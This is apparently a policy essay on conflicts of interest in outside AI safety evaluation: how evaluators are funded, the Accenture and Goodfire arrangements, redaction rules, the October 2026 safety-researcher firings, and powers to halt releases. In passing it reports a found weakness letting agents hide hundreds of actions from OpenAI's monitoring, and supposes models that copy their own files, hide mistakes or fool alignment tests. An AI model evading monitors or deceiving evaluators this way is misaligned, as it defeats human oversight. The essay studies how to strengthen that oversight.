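Money can also influence individual evaluators whose employer takes no money from developers. Koivula and Tlaie point out that many of the people qualified to test AI models used to work for AI companies and may still own shares they can't yet sell. An evaluator with $500,000 of a developer's shares could lose more from an unfavorable report than her employer would earn from a favorable one. Apollo doesn't let staff evaluate developers in which they have a financial interest. In a team of six, this rule might exclude the two people who best understand the systems.

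The hope of a future job is harder to deal with. METR competes with the developers for researchers, and Barnes described their pay as "skyrocketing". A tester at a nonprofit may know that the company she is testing would double her salary next year, which could affect her even if she never receives an offer.

Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods both for people who leave a developer before they can audit it and for people who leave an audit firm before they can join a developer. Similarly, members of an American accounting audit team generally have to wait a year before taking a senior financial post at the company they audited. In AI, a year is a long time to keep scarce experts away from useful work. A rule that covered only the companies they had personally evaluated would restrict them less and remove most of the temptation to favor a future employer.

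The same paper calls for compulsory disclosure of financial relationships and for standard terms of engagement, so that a developer can't shop around for a favourable auditor. Suppose one evaluator requires four weeks and the right to publish, while another will accept one week and a private report. A developer in a hurry would choose the second. If all evaluators had to require four weeks, switching would save the developer no time, although it could still pick the most lenient one.

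Evaluators have begun to set such terms themselves. The AEF-1 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. These minimums help a small organisation refuse bad terms without seeming difficult, because it can point to a rule. The standard works only as long as enough evaluators follow it. NPR reported in September 2026 that outside evaluators still had no uniform rules and had less power than the companies.

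Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit with government-approved standards that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Evaluators could then fear losing their accreditation for being too lenient, which would raise H in the earlier formula.

### Donors, friendships and shared beliefs

Some critics think that evaluators who refuse developers' money still keep their most important ties to developers. Many evaluators, their donors and the safety staff at AI companies come from a small community of people who have worried about dangerous AI for years. They read the same essays, share friends and often take jobs at one another's organizations.

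Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a major funder of AI research organisations and has had close personal ties to AI developers. When it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that its head, Holden Karnofsky, shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister. Amodei went on to run Anthropic, where Karnofsky later joined him, and Christiano became head of AI safety at the US government's AI safety institute. Epoch AI's *Support us* page lists a grant of about $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026.

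METR has a more distant tie of the same kind. It gets some of its donations on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes Jaan Tallinn's money. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. METR's rule on its public page covers donations from AI companies' employees and doesn't mention investors. Tallinn has spent years warning about AI, so he may well want METR to be hard on Anthropic, even though his shares alone would suggest the opposite.

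*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that this network is a reason to distrust the evaluators' independence, and that they may keep quiet for fear of losing access. It also argues that their whole approach assumes someone will stop a dangerous system once the evaluators have found it. If nobody does, their tests may mainly reassure the public while development continues.

Criticism from the other side came in October 2025, when David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was talking about a developer, but the same suspicion could easily extend to evaluators whose donors and staff share Anthropic's fears. Evaluators will tend to exaggerate danger if Sacks is right, and to make developers look more responsible than they are if the essay is right.

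In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht suggests how both complaints could be partly true. A frightening result gets attention from journalists and donors. It can also suit the developer, because a model that can hack or scheme sounds powerful. Evaluators therefore have a reason to look for dramatic abilities and less reason to study how often a model misbehaves. He also points out that the same donors fund evaluators and campaigners who want the law to require evaluations. An opponent can then say that the campaigners are trying to create work for organisations that share their donors. The proposal by Brundage and colleagues is open to this objection because its contributors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, all of which might do the work it recommends.

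Defenders of the evaluators reply that expertise is rare and that people who understand a new technology will know one another, as bank regulators and bankers do. Friends can also disagree in public, so it is fairer to judge an evaluator by what it has published than by its staff's personal ties to developers. METR's record gives this defence some support, because METR has publicly criticised one of Anthropic's risk reports.

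That reply is more convincing for published conclusions than for choices nobody sees, such as which risk to study first or when to stop asking questions. Shared beliefs could affect those choices even when the evaluator is honest. Ties of friendship and belief are therefore worth disclosing and sometimes justify recusal, but they don't show that a particular report is wrong.

Leicht suggests that evaluators be for-profit firms with less of a mission, hired by government institutes or civil society groups with no stake in the industry. Who hires the evaluator seems to matter more than whether it is for-profit. Rating agencies were for-profit both before and after they began to charge issuers, but charging issuers pushed S&P's ratings up. A nonprofit whose donors come from one small community might get some of the benefit of Leicht's proposal by recruiting donors and reviewers who think its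 fears are exaggerated.

### Pools, levies, taxes and lotteries

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct payment | The developer | The developer | Evaluator fears losing the client |
| Donations | Donors | Usually the developer, by granting access | Donors' views and the need for access |
| Voluntary pool | Developers together | The fund | Developers can leave |
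| Compulsory levy | Developers together | The fund or a regulator | Developers can lobby over the terms |
| Government payment | Taxpayers | The government | Politics and budget cuts |
| Random assignment | Any of these | A lottery among qualified evaluators | Too few evaluators |

Koivula and Tlaie describe a voluntary pool to pay assessors. Each large developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At 2025 levels this came to between $10 million and $50 million per company, roughly what a large American company pays its financial auditors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and choose and pay the assessors, who would rotate after a set period. The fund would grow with the industry's spending. A company that spent $200 billion would contribute $100 million, more than METR's record fundraising.

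One proposal would start a pooled fund for evaluators through the Frontier Model Forum, which already has the members and a small safety fund. That is practical, but the developers' own industry body would be a poor permanent home. A pool also hides a developer's influence unless the fund has real control. If one company supplied a third of the money and could leave at any time, the fund's managers would fear losing it much as an evaluator fears losing its only client.

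Under a compulsory levy, an AI developer can't threaten to stop paying its evaluator. American public companies have paid such a levy since the Enron scandal to support the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects their auditors. But companies that have to pay can still bargain over the terms. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help fund the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) reviews of new medicines, and the agency has agreed to deadlines in return. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that medicines approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other medicines did. FDA staff disputed some of the data. Even so, an AI levy shouldn't come with a promise to finish every test by a short deadline.

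Government payment is simpler, and it suits tests that depend on secret information about attackers. But it makes taxpayers pay instead of the companies that create the risk. A government could combine the two by collecting a levy and using it to hire private evaluators, which would leave the public institute free to check the evaluators' work.

None of these funding sources determines who chooses the evaluator. A lottery would settle the choice, and in 2010 the US Senate voted for a similar system, in which a board would have assigned rating agencies to certain complex bonds instead of letting issuers pick. The final law required only a study, which the regulator published in 2012, and issuers still choose who rates their bonds. The proposal failed even though generous ratings had played a large part in the financial crisis two years earlier, so AI campaigners can't assume that a disaster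 will be enough to get a similar rule passed.

Developers could try random assignment on a small scale without waiting for a law or a fund. Each could name four evaluators it trusts to test a model's hacking ability, promise not to remove any of them for two years, and let an outsider draw one at random for each new model. The developer would still control the list and could still pay the evaluators. But an evaluator that reported a score of 55% when the launch team had hoped for 38% would still have a one-in-four chance of testing the next model.

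## Safety consultants who also advise or sell to the developer

A developer can reasonably choose a safety consultant for their expertise rather than by lottery. A conflict of interest arises when the consultant's firm also evaluates the developer or makes money from selling its products.

### What a consultant can do for someone with two duties

Suppose the safety lead in the hacking example has the 38% score and a launch on Friday, and suspects the test was too short. She hires a consultant who has tested similar models elsewhere. He tells her that scores on such tests usually keep rising for a month, and suggests a tool her team hasn't tried. She now has a better estimate of p, the chance that the model is dangerous. She can also forward his memo to the executive in charge of the launch, who will find it harder to dismiss than one employee's worry. Because the request for three more weeks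 now comes partly from someone whose bonus the executive doesn't set, D, what she stands to lose by causing a delay, falls.

A second opinion can help even if the consultant has no power over the decision. OpenAI describes outside assessors as a protection against "self-confirmation". The experts who reviewed its gpt-oss experiment got the company to change the procedure.

Many hospitals employ similar advisers, called ethics consultants, who help when doctors, nurses and families disagree about treatment but can't overrule anyone. Schneiderman and colleagues (2003) ran a randomised trial of these consultations with 551 intensive-care patients whose treatment was in dispute. Among patients who died in hospital, those whose cases went to a consultant spent fewer days there and on ventilators, while the overall death rate didn't differ significantly. Most of the staff and families involved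 found the consultations helpful. But everyone in those cases already knew there was a dispute, whereas a safety lead at an AI company has to admit to a problem before anyone can advise her on it.

### What the client controls

A developer that hires a safety consultant chooses which question the consultant answers. It might ask whether its monitoring catches a model that tries to copy its own files, when the more important question is whether anyone reads the warnings. The consultant can answer the developer's question accurately and never find out whether anyone does.

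The client also usually owns the report. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a report by the security firm Mandiant to customers who were suing over a data breach. The bank had argued that the report was confidential because its lawyers had commissioned it. The customers got the report only by going to court after the breach. If an AI developer sets aside a consultant's warning and nothing goes wrong, outsiders will probably never hear of it.

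Another problem arises when a consultant reviews his own work. Suppose he designs a monitor that catches 180 of 200 simulated attacks, and a year later the developer hires him to assess it. If he uses the same attacks, he will get about 90% again, while a different firm with different ideas might get 60%. This could happen even if he isn't protecting his reputation and someone other than the developer pays him, because he still hasn't thought of the attacks he didn't think of the first time.

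This could easily happen in AI, where few firms have the skills to build tests. ITPro reported that the testing firm Irregular was the source of the "misconfigurations" behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer might sensibly ask Irregular's staff to help with repairs, since they may understand those faults better than anyone, but it would be unwise to rely on them alone to judge whether the repairs had worked.

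### Accenture at Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, six days after Dario Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators, Anthropic appointed the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will evaluate and red-team models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. With the employee-level access Anthropic has promised, embedded evaluators could watch a model in training, follow the decisions about its release and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. As described, this arrangement is broader than any of the agreements OpenAI announced in November.

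Besides Anthropic's direct payment for Faculty's work, each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. That figure doesn't show how much Anthropic will pay Faculty.

Anthropic had already announced a joint business group with Accenture in December 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). The plans included a practice built around Claude, Anthropic's family of models, and training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Accenture therefore has a reason to want businesses to adopt Claude. If Faculty reported that Claude deceives its users, its colleagues at Accenture would find their Claude services harder to sell.

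Accenture is also one of Anthropic's customers, but it is willing to limit its use of Claude. According to Mint's *Accenture sets ₹2,700 per employee monthly limit on Claude AI usage*, the company told staff that from 1 October most of them could use only $29 worth of Claude a month, though some had been using more than $1,000 worth.

Accenture's relationship with Anthropic became more complicated in October. Anthropic and the investment firm Hg are backing a new European consultancy that will send AI engineers into businesses, and Accenture had done most of this work for Anthropic until then, according to etailment's *Anthropic-Beratung* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. Neither Anthropic nor Accenture would comment. Accenture's shares fell by more than 4% that Friday. Anthropic could now reward or punish Accenture by steering customers towards one consultancy or the other,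 without changing the evaluation contract. The rivalry might also bias Accenture towards harsher evaluations.

Anthropic said Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI would inform the evaluations, which is a sensible reason for choosing it. The deal isn't exclusive, and Anthropic was discussing a trial with METR and other organisations that would use their own funding, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. Accenture also has far more people than a small nonprofit and could survive losing one client.

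Critics quickly objected. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, pointed out that Anthropic had announced the payment on the same page as its preference for pooled or government funding. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter that day saying evaluators should have no "other significant commercial business" with leading developers. Accenture appears not to meet this condition.

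Accenture plans to evaluate other developers as well, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Evaluating them would make Accenture less dependent on Anthropic but wouldn't necessarily remove the conflict. Accenture had announced a similar business partnership with OpenAI a few days before its deal with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025).

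Anthropic promised to share more details once the evaluation began. By the end of November, neither company appeared to have published any findings or announced that the work had begun, so the objections are based on the terms of the arrangement, not on anything Faculty has done.

### Goodfire at OpenAI

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its researchers will work inside OpenAI and use a model's internal signals during training to look for known risks and odd behaviour. Goodfire calls this "model forensics", according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI lists it among its embedded assessments, but thezvi thought it looked a lot like contract work.

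If Goodfire finds that a training run is teaching a model to hide its mistakes, it will help OpenAI correct the run. This could do more for safety than a critical report six months later. But Goodfire would then have helped shape the model, so if it later vouched for the model's honesty, it would partly be judging its own repairs.

OpenAI explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. IT之家 adds that Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers. Goodfire's refusal suggests that OpenAI doesn't control it, but a firm that hopes to sell to every developer has reason to keep all of them happy. OpenAI's rival Anthropic is also an investor in Goodfire, but it put in only $1 million of a $50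 million funding round, so this tie probably matters less than the hope of future sales.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Financial auditors have argued about such arrangements for decades. In 2000 Enron, an energy company in Houston, paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $25 million to audit its accounts and $27 million for other services. Some of those services concerned partnerships that Enron used to hide debts and inflate its profits. A committee of Enron's board later found that Andersen had charged $5.7 million for advice on two sets of these deals, LJM and Chewco. Andersen then approved accounts that depended on the deals.

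In February 2001, Andersen's partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. One of them wrote afterwards that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year, and the firm kept the client. Carl Bass, an in-house expert at Andersen, had objected to some of Enron's accounting. Enron complained, and in March Andersen took him off Enron matters. Enron went bankrupt that December.

Enron's fees came to less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, which weakens the argument that Accenture is too large to care about one client. The partners who handled Enron had far more to lose than the firm did, and Faculty's managers might be in a similar position. Accenture was once Andersen's consulting arm, but it broke away in 2000 and didn't audit Enron.

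The other services may not have been decisive, because an audit fee of $25 million alone gives an auditor good reason to please a client.

### The limits that Congress set

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bans an auditor from selling certain services to a public company while auditing it. These include bookkeeping, designing financial computer systems, valuing assets, running the internal audit and performing management's functions. The auditor can still sell other services, such as most tax advice, if the audit committee of the client's board approves them in advance. It can also sell the banned services to companies it doesn't audit. In 2014, the European Union generally capped an auditor's fees for permitted extra services at 70% of its average audit fees over the previous three years.

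The US regulator's rules on auditor independence rest partly on the principle that auditors shouldn't audit their own work, act as the client's managers or argue the client's case. Under a similar rule for AI, Goodfire could help debug OpenAI's training runs or give an opinion on the safety of those runs, but not both.

Accenture's main conflict is different, because much of its other business with Anthropic involves selling Claude to third parties. Older American rules also cover this kind of conflict, forbidding most joint business between an auditor and its client but letting the auditor buy the client's products as an ordinary customer. In 2004 a judge at the Securities and Exchange Commission barred Ernst & Young from taking on new public audit clients for six months because it had audited the software company PeopleSoft while building a consulting business around PeopleSoft's products.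 The ruling did not require proof that PeopleSoft's accounts were wrong. By this standard, Accenture could probably keep its Claude subscriptions but would have to choose between the joint business group and the evaluation.

### Whether other fees make audits worse

Research gives less support to these bans than the Enron case does. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) studied about 3,000 American companies and found that those paying their auditors more for services other than auditing made larger profit adjustments based on managers' estimates, and more often narrowly met analysts' forecasts. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) re-examined the question and found that the link with adjustments largely disappeared when they controlled better for each company's performance.

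DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found that auditors who earned more from non-audit services were no less likely to warn that a struggling client might soon fail, even though clients hate this warning.

Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) studied companies that had to correct their published accounts. They found no significant link between corrections and auditors' fees for designing financial systems or for internal audit, two of the services Congress had just banned. Companies that bought tax advice from their auditors corrected their accounts less often, perhaps because the auditors had learned more about the business. Similarly, a consultant who knows a developer's training system might notice a danger that someone new to it would miss.

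These studies compare companies that chose how much to buy from their auditors, whereas the Gujarat experiment assigned auditors at random. Honest companies may be more willing to give their auditor access to every part of the business, which would hide any harm the fees cause. Current fees may also be the wrong thing to measure, because an auditor who hopes for a contract has more reason to please a client than one who already has it. Causholli, Chambers and Payne (2014) found signs that, before the 2002 Act, auditors were more lenient with clients that later bought more services from them.

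The studies suggest that extra fees don't compromise most audits. This offers AI developers little reassurance, because financial auditors work to detailed standards and investors can sue them, while an AI evaluator who stops testing early has probably broken no rule.

### Telling a consultant from an evaluator

A firm's role is clearer from who sets the question, who receives the answer and who may publish it than from the word "independent" in an announcement. If the developer controls all three, the firm is a consultant. An evaluator must be able to choose what to investigate within the agreed scope, report to people outside the developer and publish its conclusions even if the developer dislikes them.

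| Work | Who sets the question | Who receives the answer | Who may publish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety consulting | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Mainly OpenAI | Mainly OpenAI's researchers | Goodfire will share some findings; its right to publish criticism is unclear |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic has named broad tasks; details are unsettled | Unclear | Unclear |
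| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Apollo, within an agreed scope | OpenAI and the public | Apollo, after possible redactions |

The rule applies to each job separately, since a firm can advise one developer and evaluate another. It also needs an exception for self-review, because a firm that designed a safeguard shouldn't judge it, even if the firm has full rights to publish.

Faculty's role will depend on terms that Anthropic hasn't yet announced. It will be an evaluator with a serious conflict of interest if those terms let it publish a warning about Claude without Anthropic's permission, and a consultant with unusually good access if they don't.

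## Publishing findings, raising alarms and stopping a release

Suppose that on Tuesday an outside team gets the hacking model to score 55%, and the developer plans to launch it on Friday with the 38% score in its system card. The team has the right to publish its result, but a report that comes out in two months can't affect Friday's launch. Whether the launch changes depends on whom else the team may tell before then and what those people can do.

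An evaluator could have up to five powers: to advise the developer, publish its findings, take them to the board, take them to a government body, and block the release. Most evaluators can only advise the developer and publish their findings.

| Who has the finding | Furthest they can clearly take it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Safety consultant | Advice to the developer | The client may shelve the report |
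| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Advice to the chief executive | Leadership can decide without it |
| METR at Anthropic, early 2026 | Publication | No known procedure if Anthropic had refused to fix a fault |
| Apollo, METR and Transluce at OpenAI | Publication | Confidentiality; any right to go to the board is unclear |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Publication of some findings | Its right to publish criticism is unclear |
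| Faculty at Anthropic | Advice to the developer | Other terms not yet announced |
| UK AISI | Government, since it is part of one | No power over the release |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Blocking the release | Relies on what management shows it |

An evaluator can also refuse to give an opinion. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of its assessments, records that Apollo declined to provide any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic released the model anyway. A refusal may mean only that the evaluator lacked good evidence, so it is a weak warning unless the evaluator explains it.

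### What a developer can remove from a report

The public depends on an AI company or its evaluators to disclose a faulty test or a blind spot in the company's monitoring, because these problems have no outside victim to report them. Other safety incidents do have victims who can speak, and OpenAI itself learned of the July attack from Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, therefore slightly overstates the case in saying that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

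Apollo plans to publish two reports on its work at OpenAI, including the questions it couldn't assess. Under the terms quoted by thezvi, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence behind a conclusion, but cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can say how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

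Suppose Apollo finds that a monitor missed 40 of 100 simulated attacks because it never read one type of log. OpenAI would have a good reason to conceal the type of log until it had fixed the fault, since an attacker could use that information. It would have a much weaker reason to conceal the number of missed attacks. If it removed both, Apollo could still write that the monitoring had a serious gap and that the public version left out the evidence. Readers would be warned but could not check the evidence themselves. If Apollo considered the number harmless and OpenAI called it confidential, it is unclear who would decide.

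These terms are better than some that evaluators accepted earlier in the year. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring system. They found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the system. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had redacted. OpenAI said it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't checked this.

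In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the work's scope and terms. METR (2026) disclosed that the investigators also changed the draft's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response to other feedback from OpenAI. The changes may have made the report fairer. But a company that wants a gentler report can largely get one through changes in emphasis and tone, without removing any facts.

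| Assessment | What the developer can keep from the public | What the evaluator can tell readers about it |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation | Any non-public information beyond the agreed description | Why the redactions matter |
| Summer test of OpenAI's monitoring | The full report, and sensitive details in the summary | Nothing about specific redactions without OpenAI's agreement |
| Apollo's November terms | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | How redactions affect the conclusions |
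| Transluce's November terms | Results about models used only inside OpenAI | What access it requested and received |
| Proposal by Charnock and colleagues | Narrowly defined sensitive information | Whether redactions are material to the conclusions |

According to thezvi, Transluce's terms don't allow it to share results about internal-only models with the public. If Transluce discovered that one of these models could fool OpenAI's alignment tests, OpenAI would know, but the public might not find out until the model was released, if it ever was. The Hugging Face attack happened during internal testing, so this rule could keep the public from learning about the same kind of danger that led to embedded assessments.

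Charnock and colleagues would let a developer correct factual errors and redact sensitive information within a fixed period, while the evaluator kept editorial control. They want detailed reports at least every three months, after which the developer would explain which recommendations it will adopt and when, and why it rejected any others. They recommend against letting developers block publication, even if the public learns that the assessment took place. Such an exit clause might persuade a nervous company to take part, but the company would be most tempted to use it after a bad result.

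### Findings that depend on a conversation

Apollo has less freedom to publish what OpenAI employees tell it than what it finds itself. It can use information from a conversation with staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it, meaning that OpenAI confirms it on the record, or if Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how this limits the conclusions.

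Some such rule is reasonable because an engineer may misunderstand a monitor or repeat a rumour. In the hacking example, suppose a company tester tells the evaluators that better tools would have pushed the score past 50%. They can check this by building the tools. If she adds that her manager stopped the test to protect the launch date, no experiment can confirm it. Unless the evaluators find a message that proves it, they need OpenAI to confirm a claim that would embarrass it. They can report that OpenAI refused to confirm the claim, but readers won't know whether it refused because the claim was false, confidential, or true and damaging.

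The request for attestation may also expose the tester. If only four people attended the meeting she described, her manager can probably guess who talked. Apollo could make her somewhat harder to identify by submitting many statements together, including unimportant ones. It could then publish the totals, if its terms allowed that. Readers would learn something if OpenAI had attested to 27 of 30 statements and refused to attest to the three about launch dates.

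Evaluators rely on staff to point them to problems and records they wouldn't otherwise know about, and staff will do this only if they believe talking is safe.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Three safety researchers published a letter on 8 October, the week after OpenAI fired them. They urged the company to admit outside evaluators as it had promised, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and keep an open dialogue with outside safety researchers. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, Korbak as OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. The third, Jasmine Wang, had promoted "pacing", the idea of slowing the most advanced AI development so that safety work can catch up.

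Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, verbally but not in writing, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. It didn't specify what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that appears in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

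Balesni wrote that the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking its intellectual property. He denied it. The letter states that he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the three said they had discussed their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. They also denied being the source of a news story about OpenAI models that are harder to monitor.

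Wang's case concerned an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and its IT staff hadn't removed the access when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive immediately.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that "a thorough investigation" had found that all three broke clear policies on sensitive information. Its research leaders said there had been a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the letter covered, and denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns. The full statement is in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Huo reported that OpenAI also told NPR the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem wasn't limited to their work with an outside evaluator.

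The public doesn't know what information the three researchers allegedly mishandled, which rules they broke, or what the investigation found. OpenAI said it generally keeps employment matters private. METR might know what Korbak told its staff, but it declined to comment. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi points out that it is also unclear whether OpenAI ever told the three about the further breach it mentioned.

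This evidence doesn't rule out either account, and both could be partly true. An employee can break a real rule in good faith, and the company can still enforce it more strictly because that employee has annoyed it. The three have their reputations to protect, and OpenAI can defend itself without revealing the information outsiders would need to test its defence. Korbak feared that the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but METR was among the evaluators OpenAI announced in November, though with narrower access than METR wanted.

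Unclear rules could make the dismissals a stronger deterrent to other staff. The letter describes the Hugging Face investigation as unprecedented and OpenAI as developing its policies in real time. An employee who can't tell which of Korbak's conversations led to his dismissal has to treat all of her own as risky, which raises D in the earlier formula. The three asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A useful rule might let staff answer any question within an assessment's agreed scope, list the few things they may not share, and name someone who can settle doubtful cases the same day.

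### What whistleblower laws and company policies protect

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars developers from punishing employees who report serious danger, but it protects only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their own manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell anyone who uses it, every month, what they are doing about the report.

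The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the act. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage. A tester who has seen a model design a working weapon would probably qualify. The tester with the 38% score has a weaker case, because her complaint is that nobody knows how dangerous the model is. Her case might be stronger if the system card misled readers about the risk, since the act also bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

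Outside evaluators aren't on the act's list of people to whom an employee may report. The act could have protected Korbak if he had told the attorney general about a specific danger, but it doesn't protect a conversation with METR by itself. He may still have been protected for concerns he raised with his managers. If so, and if he could show in court that those concerns contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway.

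Companies can promise more than the law requires. OpenAI, for example, has a published policy against retaliation and an anonymous line for reporting concerns. But such a policy doesn't help an employee much if she and the company disagree about whether she raised a concern or leaked a secret.

An evaluator's own staff may have even less protection, because they don't work for the developer. Charnock and colleagues want contracts to let these staff report serious dangers or wrongdoing to the authorities without retaliation from the developer or their own employer. A developer could reasonably worry that such a clause would let one mistaken evaluator disclose its secrets to the authorities. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that setting practical limits on what evaluators can report may be difficult.

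### Taking a finding to the board or to government

Whistleblowing is a poor substitute for an agreed procedure, because it asks one person to risk her career every time the company ignores a finding. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators report first to a named senior employee who is accountable for the developer's response. They would take serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body. If that failed, they could send a largely unredacted report to a government body chosen in advance.

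The senior employee may have reasons to play down a finding or may lack the authority to act on it. Board members have the authority but may meet rarely. A government official may lack both the expertise to judge the evidence and the legal power to act on it. Charnock and colleagues also expect developers to be less willing to invite evaluators who could report directly to the government, so they treat direct reporting as a later improvement while assessments remain voluntary.

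They leave open which findings should trigger escalation. One possible trigger is evidence that a model has crossed a threshold in the developer's own safety framework when the developer has reported that it hasn't. The hacking result would qualify, because 55% is above the threshold and the developer's reported 38% is below it. The rule would also need deadlines, or the company could launch the model before the head of safety had responded. If the head of safety had one day to respond and the board's committee had another, a finding made on Tuesday would reach the committee before Friday's launch.

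In June, an on-site evaluator who recognised the danger could have used such a procedure to challenge OpenAI staff's advice that the suspicious cybersecurity test could continue.

### Who can stop a release

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, executives and directors decide whether to stop a release. In the United States, developers don't need a government agency's approval to launch a general AI model. The European Commission doesn't approve models before launch either, but under the European Union's AI Act it can request that a company restrict or withdraw a model already on the market.

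Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that on 31 October twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives urged Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers and keep OpenAI's model pause in place until independent oversight existed. OpenAI didn't have to comply, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra the day after it announced the embedded assessments, before Transluce had started work.

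A developer can also promise in advance to stop, as Anthropic did in 2023, when its safety framework committed it to pause if its models' abilities outgrew its safeguards. An evaluator who found such a gap could then point to the published promise. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0 of the framework, effective 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

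The change makes an unfavourable finding less powerful. If evaluators showed that a model can help amateurs make a biological weapon and that Anthropic's safeguards don't reliably prevent it, the old policy would have required a pause on that finding alone. The new policy also requires Anthropic to consider how far ahead of its competitors it is. The evaluators haven't studied that, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in underestimating its lead.

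Anthropic has a serious case for the change. If it stops and a less careful company takes the lead, the world may get the same dangerous ability with worse safeguards. But every developer can reason this way. If three companies are level and each will pause only with a clear lead, none will pause, even if all three would prefer that everyone did. They could avoid this if each promised to pause when the other two did, but someone, perhaps embedded evaluators, would have to check that they had stopped.

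### Monitoring committees in clinical trials

Medical researchers have long had to decide who should be able to stop a risky project that its sponsor wants to finish. In many large drug trials, a data monitoring committee, usually a few doctors and a statistician, reviews the results while the trial is still running. The drug company and the treating doctors normally don't know which patients are receiving the drug and which are receiving the comparison treatment. An independent statistician gives the committee the results for each group, so its members can detect any harm from the drug before the company can. They then recommend that the trial continue, change or stop.

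In December 2006, the committee for a trial of Pfizer's heart drug torcetrapib in about 15,000 people found that 82 patients taking it with a standard treatment had died, compared with 51 taking the standard treatment alone. The committee recommended stopping the trial, and Pfizer, which had spent about $800 million on the drug, abandoned it the same day. The committee had no legal power to stop the trial, but if Pfizer had continued, it would have had to explain to regulators, ethics boards and eventually juries why it was giving patients a drug that the committee thought was killing them.

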